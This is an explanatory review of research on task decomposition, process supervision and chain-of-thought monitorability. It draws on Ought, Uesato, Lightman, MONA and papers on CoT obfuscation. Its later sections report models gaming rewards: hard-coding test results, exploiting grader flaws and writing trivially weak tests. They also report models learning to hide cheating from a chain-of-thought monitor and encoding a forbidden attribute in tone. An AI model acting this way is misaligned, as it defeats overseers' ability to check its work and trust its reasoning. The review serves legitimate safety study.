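In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them check answers in pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku, and that answering any interesting question had required enormous trees of sub-questions. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out what a music review said about an album. The judge could question two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying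 to mislead.

These trees grew large too. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of those they tried suited only the rules of this game. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports the next, simpler experiment in detail. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, with short quotes supporting each sub-claim, and a second expert added quotes that counted against it. Each judge saw one step, but never the review, and estimated how likely the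 step's conclusion was given the evidence shown. An argument passed only if every step passed.

At least four people judged each step. The researchers then had to choose how to combine their judgments and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. With the settings that worked best for each kind of argument, the results were:

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
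|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw single steps did better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time, so they did detect some bad arguments. But they also rejected more than half of the true claims, and the researchers chose these settings after seeing the data. With another reasonable setting, which passed a step if its median judgment was above 75%, accuracy on the longest arguments fell to 55%.

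The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about whether the same evidence supported the same claim. The longest arguments averaged only about four steps, so the disagreement can't have come from large trees.

Isolating the sub-questions caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Other remarks in the review, such as one that a character had finished college, showed that they were older. The second expert couldn't fit those remarks into a short quote, and the judges saw only 200 characters of quotes against the claim. Someone reading the whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters, would have seen all the remarks.

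In other cases, the judges had what they needed but missed a gap in the logic. One argument concluded that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world. Its sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

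Ought thought larger trees would help by making each step simpler and leaving room for indirect evidence. But a larger tree also gives judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If they wrongly rejected one sound step in 20, and their errors were independent, a sound argument of five steps would pass 77% of the time and one of 50 steps only 8%. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger. Arguments with sub-claims did not clearly do better than those without, even though some of the judges who assessed them saw more text. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, choosing ones that suited arguments of the size tested.

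According to a reply in *AMA: Ought* in August 2022, research on factored cognition was continuing inside Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, and a few researchers elsewhere were interested. The experiments with people had stopped well short of the large trees of sub-questions in the original proposal.

### The same questions in one context and in many

Researchers can repeat a split thousands of times with a language model and compare the results with the same model's work on undivided questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with the relative of Claude 1.3 that answered the question about the two bands. They used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four collections. HotpotQA and StrategyQA need several facts per question, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

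In the isolated method, the model wrote sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and chose a final answer from the results in a last call. The model decided how to split the question, but the researchers had shown it 14 solved examples, which they revised whenever they noticed it making a characteristic mistake.

The table compares this with a chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers sub-questions in one context. The first row is for a model that saw the same 14 questions with their answers and wrote no steps.

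| Method | Right | Answers changed by a corrupted step | Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples, no written steps | 79.7% | Not applicable | 16.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Sub-questions in isolated contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. The drop was largest, at 5.3 points, on elementary science questions, which have few parts to separate. On those questions, the isolated method did worse than the model that wrote no steps. On HotpotQA, where the parts are separate facts, it beat that model by six points.

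Some of the loss came from badly written sub-questions. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated the sub-question. At other times the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

In return, the answers depended more on the steps. In Lanham and colleagues' corruption test, answers changed about three times as often with either form of sub-questions as with chain of thought. But more than two thirds of the corrupted versions contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, so a model that simply followed its steps would have changed its answer about twice as often as the model did with isolated sub-questions.

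### What the isolation added

In the test with a suggested answer, the user wrote, "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong choice. Accuracy fell more with sub-questions answered in one context than with a chain of thought. The other test used a subtler bias, in which every solved example had "A" as its answer. This had little effect on any of the three methods that wrote steps. Averaged over the two tests, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a chain of thought, 16.0 with sub-questions in one context and 3.6 with isolated sub-questions.

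Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't explain why the one-context version did worst, but their other results suggest a reason. In one context, the user's suggestion can bias any sub-question or sub-answer. The model often asked a sub-question about each answer choice in turn, which gave it a chance to write something favorable about the suggested one. In the corruption test, its final answer also followed its sub-answers much more closely than it followed an ordinary chain of thought, so a biased sub-answer would distort the final answer more. If this is right, the sub-question format increased the steps' influence on the answer without making the steps more trustworthy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by moving the biased sub-answers into a prompt without the suggestion.

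The format and the isolation therefore seem to have different effects. Most of the increase in sensitivity to corrupted steps appeared when the model wrote sub-questions within a single context. Resistance to the suggestion appeared only with separate contexts, as did most of the improvement on the truncation test, where the three methods scored 10.8, 11.7 and 20.5. An overseer who asks a model to write its reasoning as questions and answers in a single reply therefore gets most of the added sensitivity to corrupted steps, but may also get a model that is easier to mislead.

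The evidence that isolation made the difference is imperfect, because the isolated version also used different instructions and a separate final call. The suggestion, which that final call could read, still lowered the isolated version's score by 9.2 points.

A further test shows how isolation protects the steps. Users described themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored those descriptions would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with an ordinary chain of thought and in 14.7% when its sub-questions were isolated. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as an improvement in faithfulness, because the ordinary chains had openly discussed the user's views. The isolated version probably flattered users less only because its sub-questions left those views out.

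Isolation thus removes whatever the sub-question leaves out, whether or not it is relevant. Here it removed a temptation to flatter, while the judges of film reviews lost the fact that a character had finished college.

### Who decides where to cut

Results on decomposition are easier to compare once it is clear who split up the problem. In early tests with GPT-3, a 2020 model, researchers at EleutherAI showed the model how to break down calculations whose structure they already knew. With three levels of nested arithmetic, writing out each stage raised accuracy from 1.6% to 17.2%. They also tested functions that each called an earlier function several times, so the work branched and the model had to make further queries. Accuracy was 22% at one level and 0.9% at three, because branching adds many steps and one wrong step spoils the result. On math word problems, where the model had to work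 out for itself which calculation to do, its accuracy with written steps was close to chance.

The programs that Reppert and colleagues built for reading research papers also used splits designed by a person, with the model making occasional choices. A developer starts with a trivial split, compares the results with known correct answers, finds the sub-task that went wrong, splits or adjusts it, and tries again. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long documents better. These programs show that people can divide such work when they have correct answers to test against, but the original hope was to use decomposition where no such answers exist.

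The most striking success is a million-step Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues, who supplied the entire plan. When a single model had to produce the whole solution, leading models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (six take 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more. When each call asked for only one move, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as some more advanced ones.

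Small pieces also kept the voting affordable. A vote counts only if whole replies match, and long replies rarely do. If a model gets each move right with probability p and each worker has to make m moves, the cost of the run grows by a factor of roughly

1/pᵐ⁻¹

At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, giving each worker 1,000 moves would nearly triple the cost, and giving each 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

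The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well because the next worker needs only the positions of the disks and the last move, however many moves came before. There is no equivalent list for a film review or for the business owner's contract in Wentworth's example. Meyerson and colleagues say that finding good ways to split a task automatically is an open question.

Dividing work well seems to have remained hard for newer models. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included six systems for dividing work automatically. Asking one model several times and taking the most common answer beat these systems in almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a lot of material to read, the automatic systems failed, but a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

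### When a fresh start is worth the handoff

Splitting a task can't give a model more information than the whole task would, because a summary holds no more about the task than the text it summarizes. Some researchers have used this to prove that a single agent should never do worse than a team that passes summaries, given the same amount of reasoning. Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs assume an agent that uses everything in a long context perfectly. Real models make more mistakes as their context fills up, so a new agent given a summary may gain more from the shorter context than it loses from whatever the summary leaves out.

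They illustrate the trade-off with an agent checking the transactions in a ledger. With c tokens in its context, the agent handles a transaction correctly with probability

e^(−0.002 − 0.000005c)

The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. A replacement agent starts with the instructions and a 300-token summary, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of losing something essential. Suppose a new agent takes over after every five transactions. On these invented but plausible figures, the chance of getting the whole ledger right is:

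| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with a real model on a ledger task. From those measurements, they predicted that a team that switched to a new agent every five steps would start to win at about ten steps. The team won in runs of 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test shorter ledgers, so the ten-step threshold is unconfirmed. The result also covers only one model and one task.

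Other experiments fit the same account. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a system that operates Android phones. The system completed 79.4% of 90 tasks, but only 53.3% when its decomposition alone was removed. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) had agents plan routes for nine robots at a time. A team whose members handled local parts of the plan reached the target in 39 of 40 runs, while a single agent reached it in 32. The gap widened with 18 robots on two floors, where the team reached the target in 19 runs and the single agent in nine. The team cost more, at 23 cents a run on the smaller task compared with 16 cents for the single agent.

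*MiroFlow* (2026) describes the opposite case. Its multi-agent version generally did better, but a single agent did better on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks whose steps tend to run in a strict sequence. In one example, an agent misread a low-resolution image and passed on the wrong result. The next agent accepted it because it lacked the details that would have revealed the error. A single agent could have caught the mistake later.

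### The price on current models

*When to Use Subagents* gives the broadest recent comparison. It tested a single agent against three existing ways of dividing work and a new one, which hands over a sub-task only where a single link seems to connect it to the rest. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Tasks | One agent | Three existing methods | Splitting at single links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
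| Writing a whole code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed much the same pattern. Splitting lowered scores on the two kinds of programming work by up to about nine points, and the more selective method nearly eliminated the loss. On research reports and everyday tasks, splitting mostly helped. The gain on research reports may come partly from extra effort, since the selective method produced nearly three times as much text as the single agent.

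Strict isolation would reduce performance by more than these figures show. Under the selective method, an agent can look up earlier results whenever it needs them, and each agent in the ledger experiment read the original instructions. Ought's workers were supposed to work without knowing the overall task. The best estimate for that stricter condition is still the 4.2-point drop from 2023, which was measured with an old model on questions that mostly took a few facts to answer. Current models may write better sub-questions, which would make the drop smaller, or they may do more with a full context, which would make it larger.

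Of the tasks in these experiments, writing research reports is the closest to the open-ended work that Ought had in mind, and agents have divided it with some success. But the best system satisfied only 55.7% of the graders' criteria. It used at most four agents and one level of splitting, and neither more agents nor deeper splitting reliably helped. With so few agents, each one still has a lot of research to do, including deciding which sources to trust and what to leave out. None of these experiments split a hard, open-ended task into steps as small as a single move in the Towers of Hanoi.

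## What training on the steps does to the model

In the experiments with isolated sub-questions, researchers changed only how they ran a finished model. Developers can also build written steps into training. If they reward a model for writing good steps, its reasoning may improve, or it may only learn to write more acceptable text. They can also collect the answers of a slow process with many steps and train a faster model to give those answers directly, without writing the steps.

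### Marking the first wrong line

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. They used grade-school math problems and a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its solutions line by line. To get feedback on steps, they showed people a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first line with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. They labelled the lines before the mark "correct" and the rest "incorrect", which produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

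The researchers then trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a solution and predicts the label after each line. A reward model can also learn from outcomes, with every line labeled "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong.

Developers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. Uesato and colleagues had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and chose among them this way. Developers can also train the model on whatever scores best, which makes it more likely to write such steps.

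| How the model learned to write solutions | How the researchers chose among its solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewards for right final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
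| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human solutions, then training against the outcome reward model | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison. Imitating human solutions counts as process supervision because people wrote every step. It produced about as many wrong answers as rewarding final answers did, but fewer of its right answers had faulty reasoning. These rates are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if two annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% if one was enough.

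The paper's best-known result, a drop in faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't compare the two kinds of feedback. The 14.0% is from an earlier, much larger model that researchers had only prompted. The 3.4% is from the last row of the table, where the method combines human-written solutions with a reward model trained on outcomes.

A model trained on final answers reached the right answer to one problem through faulty reasoning. The task was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied by 2 and answered 12.

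The outcome reward model agreed with the human labels for steps more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a wrong step was easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the result, as when a system manipulates users into giving it higher ratings.

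Annotators who look for faulty steps can check whether the text is correct, but not whether the model used it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning need not represent the model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. A model trained to imitate human solutions learns to write the steps a person would write, which could lower the rate of faulty steps even if the model still found its answers the same way.

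### Better choices from the same solutions

In May 2023, OpenAI announced the results of a larger test with contest problems and models based on GPT-4. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model.

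The reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score for the whole solution is the product:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution's score is the product of its step ratings. A solution with steps rated 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.60 scores 0.55, while one with four steps rated 0.90 scores 0.66. The first scores lower because of its one doubtful step, even though its other three steps are rated higher than any in the second.

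For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems when the reward model was trained on steps and 72.4% when it was trained on outcomes. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

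The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so all 1,860 candidates would have been the same without the step labels. The experiment therefore shows that step labels help in choosing a solution, but not how they affect a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) went further, saying that process supervision directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". That would require training the model that writes the solutions against the scores, which Lightman and colleagues deliberately left for later. Uesato and colleagues had already done this on easier problems. They got 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning, about the same as training against the outcome reward model.

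Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from a verdict on each step, under standard assumptions about coverage. Roughly, the training data has to include enough of the situations that the strategies under consideration would lead to. The result is surprising because a learner told only that a ten-step solution failed doesn't know which step to blame, so it would seem to need many more examples. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that the gap between the two methods in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms.

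They also prove that developers who can check answers or continue a solution from any point can use outcomes to compute an ideal reward for each step. This reward is the step's advantage, which is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from some point, and 70% of the time once it has written a certain line, the reward for that line is 0.3.

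This kind of reward covers every step, although nobody has judged whether any step makes sense. A nonsensical step that reliably led to right answers would earn a high reward. The theorem also doesn't affect Ought's main argument for process supervision, which was about outcomes that arrive too late or measure the wrong thing.

### When training reaches the text

OpenAI has given two reasons to expect a model to reason candidly if nobody grades its chain of thought: the model learns that it can write anything there without being punished, and training favors the chains that best help it reach a well-rewarded answer. Grading the text weakens both reasons. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2025. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), training a model directly against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can teach it to keep misbehaving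 but make the misbehavior harder to see in the text.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had seen the same thing in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). A small model had to write programs that passed two tests it could see. It could write a general solution or cheat by hard-coding the two expected results, which a hidden third test would expose. A monitor read the chain of thought, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor saw no sign of cheating. For about the first 400 rounds of training, the model cheated less. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

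In two other tasks, the model's text did not match its behavior even with no monitor. In the first, a set of hard math problems, a flaw gave full marks to any negative number. The model wrote what looked like real work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative answer. In the second, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a proof checker's language, and a program checked only that the translation was valid code. The model learned to submit trivially true statements.

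The researchers made it easy for the model to find a way to cheat, for instance by hinting at the flaw in the math task's instructions, so these results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They are still clear examples of reasoning whose steps an overseer could approve without learning anything about where the answer came from.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two other, less direct ways that training on outputs can affect the written reasoning. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start making its reasoning look safe as well. Second, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

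Even a routine training setting may affect whether a model's reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. One run had a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from moving far from its original behavior. Only the model in that run ended up with reasoning that didn't match what it did. Two runs can't establish that the penalty caused the difference, but if it did, it may have kept the text close to what the original model would have written while the reward changed the program.

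Length penalties can do harm when they remove text that the task needs. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a model had to track coin flips, and a length penalty led it to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was reasoning about.

Rewarding right answers can also make chains of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found this effect and linked it to a narrower, more predictable range of responses. Training on very hard problems produced almost no gain, and allowing longer texts during training could reduce the gain. In the more monitorable models, both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, but the answer often attended less to the reasoning. Attention doesn't establish cause, but this pattern suggests that the text can become a better guide to the answer without contributing more to it.

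### Grading the reasoning by accident

Companies that try not to train on the chain of thought sometimes do so by accident. In 2026 OpenAI built a system to detect such mistakes and found that, in parts of its training, the models that graded transcripts had been able to read the reasoning. The faulty grader handled 1.5% of the transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, examines OpenAI's inquiry in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic had a similar problem and exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward when training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

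OpenAI concluded that the training probably did little damage. Its graders gave about the same scores with and without access to the reasoning, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. In all but one, this grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI was tracking did not change substantially.

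Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But it described a kind of damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the transcripts shown to the faulty grader, and received lower scores only for those. Those transcripts would make up 15 of every million in training. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its average scores or measured monitorability.

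The amount of training makes small effects hard to dismiss. The run could have involved ten trillion tokens, according to a guess in the review. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the grades in 1.5% of the transcripts, that would affect 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than the total used in most research on how quickly such training does harm.

Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed talk of misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying. Even if it had, Redwood expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts at damaging actions. Suppression would make it harder to learn what the model is like. A model can leave out occasional remarks about its goals and still solve a problem, but it may need to write out a complicated plan.

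### A loan decision in two calls

A model may learn bad habits even when someone rewards each step separately, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. If r is the reward at each step and T is the last step, the two methods train the action at step t to increase:

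Ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

Here aₜ is the overseer's judgment, made before seeing any results, of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

One of their experiments closely resembles a decomposition with isolated contexts. In the first step, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the second, the model saw only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

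With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor, and the information was in the tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. She was supposed to get the loan if she was Welsh but not if she was English. When she was Welsh, the rewritten version described her debt as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it included a warning that she had very little money to spare.

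Every word that reached the second step was there for an overseer to read, and the decision depended entirely on those words. The view that inspectable steps should replace the hidden process relies on exactly these two properties. But because training adjusted both steps together to get a good result, the rewritten application came to carry a message that its plain meaning didn't contain. (The monitor wasn't to blame. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone.)

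With MONA, the model's decisions no longer depended on nationality, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality. MONA did not reward the first step for helping the second, so training did not encourage the model to develop a code.

A coding experiment gave a similar result. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

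The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The model learned to influence the copy through tone. This is a problem for any step-level reward calculated from outcomes, including the advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend. The method Uesato and colleagues used to train against their step reward model was close to MONA, because it treated each line as a separate task and relied on human judgments of correctness.

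MONA can't prevent a bad action that takes only one step and wins approval, and it gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and they don't recommend it for the systems of their time.

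### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues tried to make training pull the text and the output together. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ depends on how much more likely output oᵢ is after that chain than after the average chain for the same question, x:

log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(1/n) Σ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

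Suppose the model writes four chains, and then writes a program after the first. The probability of that program is 0.8 after the first chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the program were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero. Computing the reward doesn't require anyone to label misbehavior or say what to look for.

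In their February paper, Anwar and colleagues added this reward while the model was also training against a monitor. The model unlearned cheating on the programming task, never started cheating on the math task, and cheated less on the Lean task. A judge model rated how completely the chains covered the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. Coverage rose from 1.7 to 2.6 on the programming task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task. All the chains scored close to 4 for readability, even those that left out most of the reasoning.

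A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model during training that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under ordinary instructions. The judge found a deliberate attempt to exploit the grading in only about 1% of chains. The theory also allows for chains that explain an answer after the fact, which can reveal a lot about the output without having produced it.

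In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October, Anwar and colleagues used a version of the reward as a separate stage of training, to repair models whose reasoning had already become misleading. They concentrated on the least informative chains and penalized changes in what the model did after a given chain, so that it couldn't easily give old words new private meanings. One model had learned to cheat at programming and hide it:

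| Model | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| After training to write longer chains | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| After training to write informative chains | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% |

This kind of training could reveal the strategy the model was already using or replace it with another. To find out which had happened, the researchers had the model from before repair and the model from after repair each write programs from both models' chains. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the new chains. Even the old model wrote correct programs more often when given them, and it made little difference which model wrote the program after a given chain. So the reward had changed the reasoning, and the programs had changed because they depended on it. This is good evidence that training can change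 more than the wording of the chains. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

The result didn't hold everywhere. On three sets of harmful requests, the training made it easier to predict from the text whether the model would give an unsafe answer. But the researchers found no increase in how much the text affected the outcome, which they measured by cutting the chains short. The partial chains had become less misleading, because fewer set out a plan to comply that the model then didn't follow.

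### Teaching a model to write less

Written steps cost money to produce, so developers have a reason to train models to do without them. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for keeping its correct solutions short. On graduate-level science questions, its chains of thought shrank from an average of 71 sentences to 24. Its monitorability, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

The missing sentences might have been padding, or they might have recorded work that the model now did inside its forward passes. Before the training, 29% of the passages the researchers tested clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 26% afterward. If the model had cut only padding, that share should have risen sharply. The model seems to have dropped useful passages as well as padding, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

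The repair stage recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on these questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. So the model could have included much of the missing information without adding much length, but the first round of training didn't reward it for doing so.

### Answers from the tree without the tree

Distillation goes further and removes the slow process. Ought planned to automate its trees of workers in stages. It would first save each worker's action and reuse it whenever the same workspace came up again. Next, it would train a model to act as a single worker in new workspaces. At that stage the system would still split each question and leave a full record. With distillation, a model learns to answer the top question directly. In the amplification method of Christiano and colleagues, that fast model then answers the sub-questions in the next, more capable tree.

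Ought was relying on this. Some of its trees would take far too much computation to run every time, such as one that works out what a sentence means by considering every possible pair of its phrases. Ought accepted that because it expected to eventually replace the trees with learned models that need much less computation.

A reader of Ought's talk asked why anyone should split the questions if the next model is trained only on the top-level questions and answers. It would make no difference to that model whether they came from a tree of smaller questions or from a few experts discussing the problem in the ordinary way, which would be much quicker. The reader also thought the plan was circular. Ought wanted small steps because training on high-level questions and answers gives little control over how a model reasons, yet distillation is that same kind of training.

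The reader accepted that splitting a task makes sense when it is too hard for one person. That is a good reason to use the tree as a source of answers, since it may supply correct answers that no small group could. It doesn't help an overseer who wanted to inspect the reasoning, because distillation trains the fast model to match the tree's answers but not necessarily its steps (weak equivalence), and only on the kinds of question in the training data.

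The shuffling task from Christiano and colleagues' experiments shows how much the two methods could differ. The slow method works out an item's position after 12 shuffles from its position after six. A fast model might learn that the item returns to its starting place every five shuffles, so after 12 shuffles it is where it was after two. Both methods are correct for every such item, but the fast one never computes the position after six shuffles, which is the step an overseer of the slow method would check. If the fast model learned only the short cycles and guessed at the long ones, it would fail on items that the slow method handles as easily as any other.

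Nothing in the training favors the slow method's steps over a shortcut like this one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude uses parallel routes for addition, and Liu and colleagues found shortcuts in small transformers. Neither case involved distilling a tree, but in both a network learned to match the results of a step-by-step method by using a different method.

Small mismatches could also build up from one round to the next. Suppose a fast model gives the right answer 99% of the time, and the next tree sends it ten sub-questions and needs every reply to be right. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, that tree is right 90% of the time. A new model that copies this tree with 99% accuracy is right slightly less often, and a tree that needs ten right replies from the new model is right only 33% of the time. A worker who noticed that two replies conflicted could prevent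 some of these failures.

Developers can look for mismatches by rerunning the tree on a sample of questions and comparing its answers with the fast model's. But a fast substitute is most useful when the tree takes a lot of compute to run, and in those cases developers can check only a few answers.

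## What a check of every step certifies

An insurer asks a model whether to pay for damage from a burst pipe. The model writes that the policy covers burst pipes, that a plumber's report confirms the burst, and that the policy was in force that day. It recommends paying. A claims manager checks all three lines against the documents and finds nothing wrong. She might want to conclude any of five things:

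- Each step is valid. This is what she checked.
- The whole argument is sound. It isn't if the policy excludes houses left empty for more than 30 days and this house stood empty for longer. All three lines would still be true.
- These steps produced the answer. The model may have settled on "pay" as it read the claim and written the reasons afterward.
- Nothing unstated influenced the answer. The claimant's ZIP code may have made the model readier to look for reasons to pay.
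- The system will act the same way when it need not write. The insurer may later turn off written reasoning to save money.

The table shows how far four methods support each conclusion when they work as intended.

| Conclusion | Readable chain of thought | Isolated sub-questions | Process supervision | Formal proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is valid | Yes, if someone can judge it | Yes, if someone can judge it | More likely on familiar kinds of problem | Yes |
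| The whole argument is sound | Only if nothing relevant is missing | Only if the split covers everything relevant | More likely, but not shown | Yes, for the statement as written |
| These steps produced the answer | On problems the model can't do without them | Largely, though the last call can ignore them | No | No |
| Nothing unstated influenced the answer | No | Only for what a sub-question leaves out | No | No |
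| The system will act the same way when it need not write | No | No | No | No |

Process supervision happens during training, so it doesn't check any particular answer. An insurer that rewarded a model for good steps in training could expect good steps on similar claims, but someone would still have to read the steps on any given claim to check them.

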